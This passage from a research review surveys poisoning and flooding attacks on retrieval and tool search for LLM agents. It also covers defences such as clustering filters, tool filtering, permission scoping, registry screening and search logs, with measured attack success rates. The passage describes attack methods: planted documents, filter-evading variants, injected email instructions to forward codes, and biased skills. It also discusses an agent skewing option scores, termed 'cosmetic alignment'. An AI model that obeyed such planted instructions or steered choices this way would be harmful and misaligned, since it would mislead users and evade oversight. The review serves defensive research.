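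The threshold also can't cleanly separate poisoned questions from ordinary ones. Across seven embedding models, a poisoned question scored higher than an ordinary one 66% to 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Checking documents at upload has a similar problem. In *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), ten planted documents, each acceptable on its own, took all ten top places for a target question. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate uploads, the best classifier caught only 4.2% of attacks, no better than chance. A detector that also tracked search demand at retrieval time caught all of them at the same false-alarm rate. A catalogue operator may therefore need to monitor searches as well as uploads.

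### Searching wider before deleting

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) drops near-identical copies from the retrieved documents, groups the rest by similarity and deletes the most suspicious group of three or more. A group's relevance, size and tightness determine how suspicious it is, as in CoordGuard. GuardRAG retrieves ten documents instead of five so that honest ones remain after the deletion. With five PoisonedRAG documents per question, attack success across six models averaged 0.8% on Natural Questions, 4.0% on HotpotQA and 8.0% on MS-MARCO. For GPT-5, one of the six, it ranged from 0% to 6% across the question sets.

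Jiao and colleagues also tested the wider search and the filter separately, using Llama 2 and three planted documents per HotpotQA question.

| Documents retrieved | Filter | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 76% | 22% |
| 10 | No | 74% | 26% |
| 5 | Yes | 8% | 60% |
| 10 | Yes | 3% | 86% |

The filter stopped most of the attacks, and the wider search supplied legitimate evidence to replace what the filter removed. Widening the search without a filter helped very little.

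GuardRAG also treats honest passages as an attack when they agree with each other. When the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages to clean results, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. In another case, someone asked which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted documents gave Montgomery County, and four honest ones supported Lehigh County, the right answer. GuardRAG put all nine in one group and deleted them, leaving only an advertisement for flats. The model still answered correctly, presumably from its training data, but it would have had no information to answer a question about a new restaurant.

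*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) starts with 50 documents and applies up to three filters. The first sorts the documents into three groups, using a different embedding model from the retriever's, and keeps the largest. This conflicts with GuardRAG's rule, which deletes a group for being large and tight. Keeping the largest group makes sense with 50 documents, because that group must contain at least 17 and five planted documents can't fill it. With only five documents in total, planted documents can fill the largest group, and attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time.

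The second filter drops documents whose opening words nearly repeat the question. The optional third filter uses a language model's answer from memory and removes documents that clearly contradict it, unless they seem to report a genuine update.

With GPT-3.5 and the first two filters, TRIS cut attack success from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. On Natural Questions, the second filter alone cut it to 4%, and the first alone to 33%. Much of the reduction therefore comes from detecting that PoisonedRAG's passages repeat the question.

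Voting also worked in this setting. In a small test of 30 questions per set, a well-tuned RobustRAG held attack success to 6.7% on Natural Questions and 3.3% on HotpotQA. Only five of the 50 documents were planted, and voting was designed for cases like this, where poisoned documents are a small minority. But RobustRAG needed 31 to 36 model calls per question, while TRIS needed one when it used only its first two filters.

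Voting did much worse when a larger share of the documents were planted. In Jiao and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o with ten candidates, raising the number of planted documents from three to five raised attack success against ReliabilityRAG from 16% to 46% on HotpotQA. With five planted documents, the attack succeeded more often against ReliabilityRAG than against the undefended system, which gave the attacker's answer 30% of the time.

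### When attackers adapt

An attacker who knows about a filter can write documents to get past it. Jiao and colleagues first split the five planted documents into two groups that differed in meaning, and GuardRAG still held attack success to 6%. They then let the attacker write 15 documents and use feedback from GuardRAG to choose the best five. Attack success rose to 23%, still far below the 77% without a defence, and the share of planted documents that GuardRAG removed fell from 99% to 72%. Few outsiders would have this much access to the filter.

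TRIS lost more of its effectiveness when the attacker made a much simpler change, paraphrasing the question instead of repeating it. Nearly all the planted documents still reached the top 50, and the second filter caught almost none of them. Attack success on Natural Questions was 32%, compared with 45% without a defence. Turning on the memory check cut it to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The check also relies on what the model learned in training, and it removed nothing on ten questions about later events. Bin Munir and colleagues have not tested TRIS against attackers who know which embedding model its first filter uses.

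CoordGuard held up fairly well in always-remove mode. When the attacker chose passages that would get low scores, attack success rose only from 18.0% to 21.9%. The threshold version was easier to evade when the developer set a high threshold to protect ordinary searches. At the highest threshold tested, the low-scoring passages cut the share of attacked questions on which CoordGuard acted from 33% to 13%, and the attack succeeded 50.5% of the time. Planting only one passage also helps the attacker, because a lone passage has no others to form a group with. In a controlled test of always-remove mode, attack success was 21.3% with one planted passage, 6.7% with two and 8.1% with three.

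*Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed against defences that compare documents. Its passages support the same wrong answer in different styles, which spreads their embeddings apart, and one of them casts doubt on the evidence for the right answer. The researchers planted five passages per question, and the retriever returned five. An attack counted as successful only if the reply contained the wrong answer and not the right one. The table gives averages for three open models on HotpotQA. The ranges cover attackers with and without access to the retriever's internals.

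| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Divide and Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% |
| RobustRAG | 66–68% | 67–70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 90–93% | 92% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 29–36% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2–3% | 26–38% |

The earlier filters TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG group similar documents, so making the planted passages less similar to one another removed much of the filters' protection. This change could do little further damage to the two voting methods, which already offered little protection because planted passages dominated the candidate set.

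Chen and colleagues did not test Divide and Doubt against CoordGuard, GuardRAG or TRIS. Li, Guo and Xu tested CoordGuard against a related attack that supported one wrong answer with three incompatible pieces of evidence. Attack success stayed at about 15%, apparently because every passage still discussed the subject of the question. CoordGuard might therefore resist Divide and Doubt better than the older filters do, but Divide and Doubt also varies the style of its passages and limits their shared wording.

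### Deleting a bad option or restoring a good one

RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and the basic version of CoordGuard work only with the documents the search returned. They can keep a bad option from being chosen, but they can't bring back a good one that the attacker pushed out of the results. If every candidate is malicious, they can at best leave the model with no candidates.

A defence can therefore stop the attacker's answer without recovering the right one. Li, Guo and Xu looked at the questions on which the attack had succeeded without a defence. After CoordGuard deleted the top group, the model still gave the attacker's answer to 12.2% of them, the right answer to only 21.0%, and some other answer to 60.8%. It declined to answer the rest.

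Filling the empty places with new documents from a source that contained no planted passages raised the rate of correct answers from 21.0% to 40.2% and cut the rate of the attacker's answer to 8.3%. Replacements also partly restored accuracy in ordinary searches where CoordGuard had deleted an honest group, raising it from 14.5% to 27.9%. But a real system may not have a source known to be clean. When replacements came from further down a ranking that could contain planted passages, attack success was 45.3%.

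GuardRAG and TRIS can restore a missing document because they search more widely before filtering. An honest document in eighth place would never reach a model that reads the top five, but either defence could pass it on. This works only if the attacker hasn't filled the extra places too. In a small test of 25 questions, TRIS held attack success at 4% with up to 20 planted documents per question. Filling a larger candidate set takes more work, but the ToolFlood tests showed that it's possible.

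All of these tests used documents, and the defences may not work as well for tools or products. Two restaurant-booking tools don't contradict each other, so there is little to vote on. Honest tools for the same job also have similar descriptions, so deleting the group with the most similar descriptions could remove the tools the user needs. A publisher cap avoids this problem because it depends on who owns each entry, which can't be determined from the description alone.

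## Does restricting an agent's options in advance make it safer?

Control over an agent's options can also protect the user. If a designer removes the tool that sends money, an attacker who hijacks the agent can't use it, however persuasive the attack. But the designer has to guess which tools the agent can do without, and a wrong guess harms the user in the same way as a poor search, by leaving out the best option.

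### Shields before and after the choice

Restricting an agent's options in advance has been defined exactly in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some errors are too harmful to make even once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a second program, the shield, which works out which actions could lead to a forbidden state. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose and replaces the action only if it is unsafe.

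One of their examples is a hot-water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. The learner opens and closes an inlet valve and tries to save energy. Once the valve opens it must stay open for at least three seconds, during which up to 2 litres a second flow in and possibly nothing flows out. The worst case after opening it is therefore

level after three seconds = level now + 3 × 2

Opening the valve is safe when the tank holds 93 litres, because the level can reach at most 99. At 95 litres it is unsafe, because the level could reach 101. If the valve is closed at 95 litres, a preemptive shield offers the learner only one action, keeping it closed. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose to open the valve, but overrides that choice and keeps it closed.

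The tank is equally safe either way, but in the second case the designer has to decide whether to penalize the learner for the action it chose or give it the reward earned by the replacement. If it gets the reward, it may go on choosing unsafe actions indefinitely, since it isn't penalized for them. The shield has to stay on after training under both schemes.

In a simulated driving test, the car with a shield never crashed, while the car without one was still crashing at the end of training. But a shield needs at least a rough model of when an action is unsafe. Simple arithmetic is enough to build that model for a water tank, but nobody has one for a task like "deal with my email".

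### Choosing the tools before reading the mail

Tool filtering is a cruder version of shielding for language-model agents. It removes every tool that seems unnecessary, whereas a shield removes only actions that could do harm. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the model read the user's request, pick the tools the task needs and give up the rest before it opened any email, file or web page.

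Suppose a user asks an agent for a summary of today's mail, and a filter that limits the agent's tools keeps the one that reads mail and drops the one that sends it. One message contains an instruction to forward a security code to a stranger. Even if the model follows the instruction, it cannot send anything. The message could still cause the model to leave something out of the summary. And if the user had asked the agent to answer one of the messages, the filter would have kept the sending tool, and the model could have forwarded the code.

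AgentDojo combines 97 user tasks in office work, Slack, travel and banking with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. Without a defence, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of them. The tool filter cut this to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only required reading, while the attackers' goals required writing or sending.

In 17% of the cases, the tools the user's task needed were also enough for the attack. If attacks succeeded in those cases at the usual 47.7% rate and never succeeded elsewhere, the overall rate would be about 8%, close to the measured rate. The filter may have stopped nearly every attack that needed a tool it had removed, but few of the others.

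Debenedetti and colleagues describe three other ways that restricting tools in advance can fail. The agent may be unable to tell which tools it needs until it sees the result of an earlier step. If a user gives it several tasks in one conversation, a planted instruction can tell it to wait until a later task makes the right tool available. And removing tools doesn't help if the attacker only wants to influence a choice, which requires no tool, for instance with a hotel listing that instructs the model to recommend that hotel.

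### Tests from 2025 and 2026

On AgentDojo, the filter seemed to do little harm to task completion. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) re-scored the published GPT-4o runs on 76 of the tasks. With no attack, the filtered agent completed 69.7% of tasks and the unfiltered one 67.1%. Under attack, the filtered agent completed 56.1%. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports only 18.8% under attack for a tool filter on AgentDojo, so the effect on task completion seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

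The answer also depends on the tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this. An agent buying something, for example, might find it has to fetch a one-time code from the user's email, although the original request gave no reason to keep an email tool.

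| Defence, with GPT-4o | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent, which updates permissions during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL, which turns the request into a fixed program | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT, which plans first and then checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |

The low attack rates are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because an agent that can't finish the user's task often can't finish the attacker's either. But Li and colleagues also made the test harder for these defences by telling the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which removed one way of getting a missing permission. Ordinary work probably falls somewhere between the two benchmarks.

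A designer can find out by experiment which tools a kind of task needs. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen et al., 2026) removes tools in a simulated environment and checks whether the agent still succeeds. One task was to find a failed software release in the logs and report it. Agents had used the command line in 31% of runs, so it seemed necessary based on past calls. When it was removed, they still finished the task by reading copies of the logs in cloud storage. Removing the tool that reads cloud files cut success from 93% to 5%.

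Across three benchmarks, this method cut the average number of tools available to an agent from 45.7 to 9.9, and the share of tasks completed fell from 79.4% to 78.2%. In AgentDojo's attack cases, the share in which an agent took at least one high-risk action fell from 58.2% to 6.1%. Most of the remaining failures came from tasks that needed permission to change something. The four models date from 2024. Luo and colleagues also warn that the permissions will fit less well if users start asking for new kinds of task.

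Predicting permissions from the text of a request takes fewer resources but makes more mistakes. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested this on 100 invented office tasks with 15 possible permissions, weighted by risk. Limits based on the employee's department removed 27.9% of the weighted permissions. Adding a small classifier that read the task raised this to 84.4%, but 23% of tasks then lost a permission they needed. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the classifier instead lowered that share to 11% but granted more unnecessary permissions. No version met the standard Noyan had set beforehand of high precision and fewer than 10% of tasks losing a needed permission.

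It is uncertain how much any of this adds to the safety of a current model. AgentDojo's standard attack failed in all 20 of Shavit's runs against GPT-5.2 with no defence. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against Progent or its own permission system in AgentDojo tests, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to measure completed tasks. If a model resists the old attacks unaided, such tests can't measure how much the permissions contribute. The permissions might still limit the damage from a new attack or from the agent's own mistakes.

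### When the permitted tool is the problem

A rule about a whole tool can be both too strict and too lenient. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) discusses a CaMeL rule that lets a tool send money only if, roughly, the recipient comes from the user's request. The rule blocks a legitimate payment if the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the payee's details appear only in the bill. If the user does name the payee, text planted in the bill could still persuade the agent to pay too much.

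Permissions can be more specific than this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates which tools an agent can see from whether the current step needs a tool and which recipients, files or amounts it may use. Shavit measured the drawbacks of the extra detail. A language model wrote a plan from the user's request alone, and ordinary code compared each tool call in old GPT-4o runs with the plan. In the table, an attack counts as stopped if the code flagged its first harmful step.

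| What the code checks | Attack success | Ordinary tasks with a flagged call |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is in the plan | 9.6% | 16.2% |
| The same, but the agent may always read the user's own data | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| Also the arguments | 4.3% | 25.4% |
| Also the order of steps | 2.0% | 31.6% |

Letting the agent read the user's own mail, calendar and files without a check roughly halved the false alarms and let no more attacks through, because nearly every attack did its harm when the agent wrote or sent something. But fetching a web page can leak private data through the address, and when Shavit exempted fetches too, attack success under the strictest checks rose from 2.0% to 5.8%. The plans also left out a needed tool for about 15% of tasks. These figures come from replayed logs, so they assume that an agent stops at a flagged call and doesn't find another route.

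### Attacking the filter

A filter that restricts an agent's options before the agent reads anything untrusted is hard to manipulate with a planted email. However, Noyan expects the classifier to grant too much if an attacker can alter the task description, which could happen when an agent copies part of its task from a document.

An attacker can also manipulate an agent's options through the tool catalogue. Shavit assumes that the catalogue is trustworthy, which is reasonable for a company's own tools but not for an open registry. Filtering tools by their descriptions is a form of candidate generation, so an attacker who writes those descriptions could get a malicious tool permitted or crowd out a legitimate one, as in the flooding attacks on tool search.

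Updating an agent's permissions during a task lets the filter adapt when plans change, but it also gives an attacker a chance to influence the filter through what the agent reads. *Progent* (2025) uses a language model to decide whether the result of a tool call justifies new permissions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that a malicious result might lead this step to loosen the restrictions.

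### Hiding a tool or blocking its use

The two kinds of shield correspond to two ways of restricting a language-model agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, from the harness, which turns the model's output into actions and can require approval first. A designer can hide a tool by leaving it out of the scaffold, or leave it visible and have the harness refuse the call. A model might guess the name of a tool whose description is hidden, so the harness should also refuse calls to unlisted tools.

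An agent that never receives a tool plans without it, like the one that read the logs from cloud storage. Shavit suggests that this is why filtering didn't reduce the number of completed tasks on AgentDojo. An agent that is refused a tool knows that the tool exists and can ask the user for permission to use it. If an attacker has hijacked the agent, it may look for another way to do the same harm.

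Leaving tools visible also lets developers train an agent to use them sparingly, which it couldn't learn if the tools were hidden. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) found only basic security awareness in four models with access to 122 sensitive tools. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) proposes penalising an agent during training for using more authority than its task requires. The agent would still need a hard limit in case the training fails.

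Blocking an action when the agent proposes it leaves better evidence of an attack than hiding tools in advance. In *SecureGARD* (2026), a system that checks actions as the agent proposes them, GPT-4o-mini proposed an action that served the attacker in 38 of 477 attacked runs. It carried out such an action in 26 runs, and no attack reached its goal. If the relevant tools had been hidden, many of those proposals might never have appeared in the log. The operator couldn't have told whether nobody had attacked or the agent had lacked the tools to follow the attacker's instructions.

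Mistakes by the filter are also easier to find when it refuses calls than when it hides tools. If a filter hides a needed tool, the task fails and the model may appear to be at fault. A refused call can be traced to a specific tool and rule, so somebody can review it. Shavit had a reasoning model review refusals without seeing any text the agent had retrieved. With reads of the user's own data exempt, the reviewer reversed 22% to 25% of the refusals of legitimate calls and none of the refusals of harmful ones. The test didn't include attacks aimed at the reviewer.

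Blocking an action when the agent attempts it can also be more precise than restricting its options in advance, since some permissions are dangerous only in combination. Noyan tested rules against such combinations, such as access to uploaded files together with the ability to make web requests. Applying the rules in advance to everything a department was allowed to do stopped 57 legitimate tasks, 56 of which never needed both permissions in a forbidden pair. A rule that acted only when the agent tried to use the second permission should have let those 56 through, although Noyan hasn't tested this with a working agent.

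The argument for withholding is strongest for passwords and other credentials, because an agent can't leak a credential it never had, while a software flaw might let it get around a block. Noyan recommends withholding whatever the task isn't expected to need and checking for dangerous combinations while the agent works. Luo and colleagues add a way to recover from a wrong guess. When their system can't confidently classify a task, it grants only the tools that the two most likely kinds of task have in common and asks the user about the rest. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

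## Where should oversight of candidate generation sit?

Suppose an attacker floods a tool registry with entries that push the best restaurant-booking tool to sixth place in a search, and the agent receives only the top five. Each party involved could check something different. The registry has the descriptions of the attacker's entries but not the queries users will later send. The search operator has the query, the scores and the sixth-place tool. The agent has only the five tools it received, and the person who approves the booking knows only which restaurant the agent picked.

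| Place | Who runs it | Information available | Blind spot | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to the catalogue | Registry or marketplace | Each entry and its publisher | Which entries will displace others in a future search | Reviewing every new entry and update |
| Retriever | Search operator | The query, scores and near misses | Harmful entries that score well, and options missing from the catalogue | Storing records and proving results |
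| Fixed layer outside the agent | The organisation using the agent | The generated candidates and the agent's scores | Options that its own rules leave out | Extra delay and upkeep of the rules |
| The agent | AI company and developer | The user's request and the candidate set | Anything the searches didn't return | More searches and model calls |
| Review of the final action | The organisation or the user | The proposed action and its details | Better options that never reached the agent | People's time, or slower actions |

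The search operator is best placed to notice that a good option narrowly missed the candidate set. But it may have commercial reasons not to disclose the omission, so somebody else needs a way to check the operator.

### Screening new entries

ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw, shows how much work screening can involve. A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days, a net gain of about 350 a day. Reviewing the additions alone, at ten minutes each, would take about 58 hours of work a day.

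Users do little of that review, since 78% of the listings had no stars and no comments. ClawHub relies mainly on automation. According to *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), three scanners examine each new version of a skill, and a language model weighs their findings and labels the version clean, suspicious or malicious. The scanners rarely agree on which versions to flag. Across 67,453 versions, 81.9% of those with a warning were flagged by only one scanner.

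The scanners might disagree just because they look for different problems, so Xiong and Zhang had two people judge 180 skills without knowing the scanners' results. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look. These estimates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so the rates for the whole registry could differ.

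Scanning does little to prevent flooding, and publisher caps and identity checks work better. A registry can also control how it presents its entries to agents. Wang recommends putting capabilities and limits in structured fields, keeping sales text out of what the agent reads, and randomising the order of the listings. When two listings were identical, the two OpenAI models in the main study picked the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second.

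Wang argues for making these changes in the registry because fixes inside the agent work only for some models. In an exploratory test, a warning that some tools were commercial partners clearly affected one of five models. A "Sponsored" label reduced the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of the five. Wang has not tested a full registry built on these recommendations, or how a registry would verify the fields.

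An attacker rejected by one registry can try another. *Ads for Agents* (2026) lists eight official registries and client catalogues, 15 commercial directories and 18 curated lists. A registry's decision also has no effect if the search ignores it. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a registry on Amazon's cloud service that avoids this problem by leaving draft and deprecated agents out of its search results.

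### Checking the search operator

A customer who receives only the top-k list can't tell how the operator produced it. In *V3DB*, Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out that an operator could search less thoroughly to save money, use an outdated copy of the catalogue or push down items that a sponsor dislikes. Publishing the whole catalogue would let customers check, but many catalogues are private or licensed.

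In one system, the operator publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each catalogue version before answering any queries. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but an altered version wouldn't match it. If a customer later disputes a list of results, the operator produces a zero-knowledge proof that the published search procedure returns exactly that list from that version. The proof doesn't reveal the rest of the catalogue.

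With an index that had room for 8,192 entries, producing a proof took 0.8 seconds and about 12 GB of memory. A more demanding set-up with room for 65,536 entries took 24 seconds and about 480 GB. Checking either proof took roughly a hundredth of a second. The operator needs to produce a proof only when someone asks for one, so spot checks could be practical even if proving every search would not be.

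The proof starts from the query's embedding, so it doesn't show that the operator computed the embedding correctly. It also doesn't show that the catalogue was complete or that the operator used the right version. If an attacker's entries were the five best matches, the proof would confirm that the search worked correctly. V3DB therefore helps against a dishonest operator but not against someone who floods an honest operator's catalogue.

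### Guaranteeing good candidates from each group

Wang and Joachims build a safeguard into the first stage itself. A shop's search might leave out most of the relevant products from small businesses, and the second stage then couldn't treat those businesses fairly however well it ranked the rest. Their method gives each group of sellers its own cut-off. If *U*(*t*) is the average number of relevant products among a group's *t* highest-scoring ones, the operator sets a target *U*\* and looks for the smallest *t* for which

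*U*(*t*) ≥ *U*\*

The operator doesn't know *U*(*t*), so it estimates it from past clicks. People click more on products near the top partly because they notice them more, so the method divides each click by the probability that the user saw the product. If one user in ten sees a product, a click on it counts as ten. The method limits this weight so that a few rare clicks don't dominate the estimate, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty to keep the estimate cautious.

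In an invented example, the target is two relevant products from small businesses. The lower estimate is 1.3 for the top five, 1.8 for the top ten and 2.1 for the top 15, and stays above two after that. If no cut-off between ten and 15 reaches the target, the search takes 15 products from small businesses. It might need only four products from large businesses, for which the shop has more data, to reach the same target.

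One version of the rule requires the lower estimate to be above the target at the chosen cut-off and at every larger one up to a maximum. Suppose the group needs 12 places to meet the target. If the rule chose fewer, the lower estimate for 11 places must have been above the target even though the true value was below it. The margin is set so that this happens with probability at most α, for example 10%. The group therefore gets enough relevant products on average with probability at least 1 − α, even if the scoring model is biased against it.

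Wang and Joachims simulated user clicks on 30,000 queries from a Microsoft dataset. Only their two rules consistently selected enough relevant items from both groups across the amounts of data and levels of accuracy they tried. The rules chose more candidates when data on a group was scarce or the model for it was inaccurate. The extra candidates slow the second stage, which gives the operator a reason to collect better data on neglected groups.

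The guarantee is an average over many queries, so a particular query may still get no relevant products from a group. It depends on reliable group labels, and an attacker who registered as a small business would compete for the places meant for small businesses. It also assumes a fixed set of products, so it wouldn't cover a flood of new entries added after the operator had collected its click data. Larger candidate sets can also cause problems, as they did for some agents in *Magentic Marketplace*.

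### Santander's proposal

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, at the AI lab of the bank Santander, worry instead that the agent itself might misuse its power to select options. An agent that advises a bank could propose only options that follow every rule, but leave out other valid options that it disfavors. They call this "cosmetic alignment". A check on the final action wouldn't catch this, because every option on the list is allowed.

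Their design takes control of the options away from the agent. A separate program, with no goals and no memory of earlier runs, generates more candidates than the system needs. The agent scores them and gives its reasons but can't add or remove any. A rule-based program called the reducer then selects which candidates go forward.

The reducer removes candidates that break hard rules and limits how widely the scores can vary. It also drops any candidate that another one equals or beats on every measure. For example, suppose option A scores 0.9 for usefulness and 0.4 for safety, while B scores 0.6 and 0.8. Both stay because each beats the other on one measure. The reducer drops option C, with 0.5 and 0.7, because it scores lower than B on both. Option D, with 0.95 and 0.2, has the highest usefulness score but is removed because the minimum for safety is 0.3. The reducer also limits how many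 candidates come from one category and makes the final selection by weighted lottery.

An outside source fixes the lottery's random numbers before scoring begins and keeps them sealed until scoring ends, so the agent can't adjust its scores to fit the draw. A final program controls how the options are presented, requiring arguments for and against each one and facts such as the risks, and shuffling their order. If something is missing, the program blocks the output. Repeated faults stop the system until a person reviews it.

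De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tried five attacks on 15 tasks in fraud detection, payments monitoring and business reviews. The candidates came from a small, fixed pool of financial AI agents. An attack counted as successful if it biased what the system presented and was not blocked.

| Configuration | Attack success |
|---|---|
| All safeguards | 45.3% |
| No diversity rules | 57.3% |
| No limit on how widely scores vary | 49.3% |
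| No presentation checks | 48.0% |
| Random numbers revealed to the agent | 45.3% |
| Much stricter risk limit | 0%, with every output blocked |

Attacks therefore succeeded nearly half the time with every safeguard in place. The diversity rules seemed to help most, but the evidence is weak. The rates are consistent with one run per combination of task and attack, which would mean 34 successes out of 75 with all safeguards and 43 without the diversity rules. That difference could easily be chance. The paper concludes that revealing the random numbers made the system more vulnerable, but the overall success rate didn't change.

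The agent's scores remained its main source of influence. Averaged over the configurations, exaggerating the scores of a favoured option succeeded 83.3% of the time, and giving every option a score just above the minimum succeeded 74.8% of the time. Giving one-sided reasons succeeded 30.0% of the time, and trying to change the order never worked. With all safeguards on, the most favoured option's chance of reaching the final set was about 81 percentage points above an even share. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz call this bounded power because the agent couldn't guarantee the result, but the bound is loose.

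The researchers didn't test an attack that excluded options, because the agent in their design has no way to remove one. That reason doesn't rule out attacks by outsiders. The outside generator picked candidates partly by their similarity to the task, which is the kind of search that ToolFlood manipulates, and no outsider could add entries to the pool in these tests. The design might stop an agent from hiding options while still letting anyone who can publish options manipulate the search. The added safeguards would also slow the system down, by an amount the researchers haven't measured.

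### Returning candidate generation to the agent

In a follow-up, *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026) removed the outside generator to find out how much it mattered. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 300 invented banking cases per condition. For each case, the system had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline. One version of the system gave the model a written policy, and the other added fixed rules, checks on the model's reasons, outside candidate generation and sealed random numbers.

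The full set of safeguards raised accuracy from 42.2% to 90.9%. It also cut the share of deferrals that gave a human reviewer almost no useful information from 27.3% to 7.4%. But fixed rules decided about a third of the cases, and their standard explanations automatically received full marks. About 41% of the model's own deferrals were still uninformative. Part of the accuracy gain may also come from how the test was designed, because the fixed rules and the answer key both use thresholds for the same risk score.

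The researchers predicted that returning candidate generation to the agent would make its decisions more sensitive to wording. They measured how often a decision changed when they reversed the order of the details and softened the language about risk. The rate instead fell from 26.0% (78 cases) to 23.7% (71 cases). They still concluded that every part of the design was necessary. Uninformative deferrals rose from 7.4% to 9.4%, but their prediction was about sensitivity to wording.

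This result weakens the claim that outside generation is necessary, but outside generation may still prevent exclusion. Rewording a case tests how easily the model's answer changes, not whether the model hides options.

The paper also offers a proof that if an independent process fixes the candidates before the agent scores them, the agent can't remove any. This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't cover options that the independent process leaves out. In this experiment the generator supplied three candidates when there were five possible decisions, so at least two were always missing. The paper counts one language-model call per candidate, and Llama was the only model in the experiments. If Llama both generated and scored the candidates, the process wasn't independent of the agent.

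### Relying on the agent or the final check

Instructions to the agent are the easiest safeguard to add, and the agent usually has the most information about what the user wants. But instructions don't show the agent what the search left out, and in the banking tests, a written policy alone often produced deferrals that only looked careful.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* argues for checking an agent's actions as they happen. Banks check customers when they open an account and again as they use it, but an agent that has installed an approved skill can often act without further checks. Checking when the agent acts can stop a payment to the wrong person whatever caused it, including a harmful tool that the registry's checks missed.

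A reviewer who sees only the agent's final choice can do little to check its quality. Someone asked to approve a hotel at €140 a night has no reason to object unless they know about an equally good one at €110. Showing the reviewer the agent's other candidates would help only if the cheaper hotel was among them.

### Keeping a record of what was left out

Agent logs often lack the details needed to reconstruct what happened. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the data returned. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) presents TRACE, a research system that saves the complete context and every tool definition before each model call. A researcher can then read exactly what the agent received, but the record won't include any tool that the search left out.

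*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording each search separately, including the query, the search method, the index version, the results and their ranks, which results entered the agent's context, and the state of the task. These records can show, for example, that the search found a useful file but the agent's software left it out of the context.

To reveal exclusions, the log also needs scores and near misses.

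| Record | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| The exact query and any rewritten versions | Whether poor wording caused the exclusion |
| The catalogue version, embedding model and search settings | What the same search would return if repeated |
| Scores of the top 50 or so entries, with their publishers | Which options narrowly missed the cut, and who displaced them |
| Entries removed by a filter or cap, with the rule responsible | Whether a safeguard removed a good option |
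| The candidate set, in the order the agent received it | Whether the search or the agent made the mistake |

In the flooded restaurant search, a log of the top five would contain five plausible tools. A log that included the near misses would also show an established booking tool in sixth place, behind five entries that had all appeared that week. Recording 50 entry numbers and scores takes about 600 bytes, so storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Privacy is a bigger obstacle because queries can reveal users' plans or health problems, so operators would need to restrict access to the log.

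Near misses won't help if the attacker has also filled the places just below the cutoff, or if an edit has pushed a document much further down. The catalogue version is most useful in these cases, because an investigator can repeat the query on last week's catalogue, or on the current one with a suspicious publisher's documents removed, and compare the results. A document that the search found before an edit but not after it deserves a closer look.

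This works only if the operator keeps old versions. While Xiong and Zhang were studying ClawHub, its public version history and comment text became unavailable. Xiong and Zhang also had to reconstruct the March catalogue from partial records, because a later crawl had overwritten most of the original. Published fingerprints like those in V3DB would show whether an operator had altered a version it kept, but they can't restore one it deleted.

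Even a detailed log can start too late in the process. In *Selection as Power* (2026), de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz extend their design so that it learns from results. The extended design logs the candidate pool, the scores, the final set and every change to the selection rules, but not the options that never entered the pool.

### Changing the criteria instead of the options

An attacker can influence a choice without changing candidate generation. In *A Finger on the Scale*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the request, the options, their descriptions and their order the same. They changed only a skill that told the agent how to compare the options, adding reasonable-sounding criteria and examples that favoured one product. They didn't allow the skill to include an instruction to choose that product.

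| Task | Original skill | Altered skill |
|---|---|---|
| Sports products: share of answers choosing the target brand | 37% | 81% |
| Python software packages: share choosing the target package | 0% | 63% |

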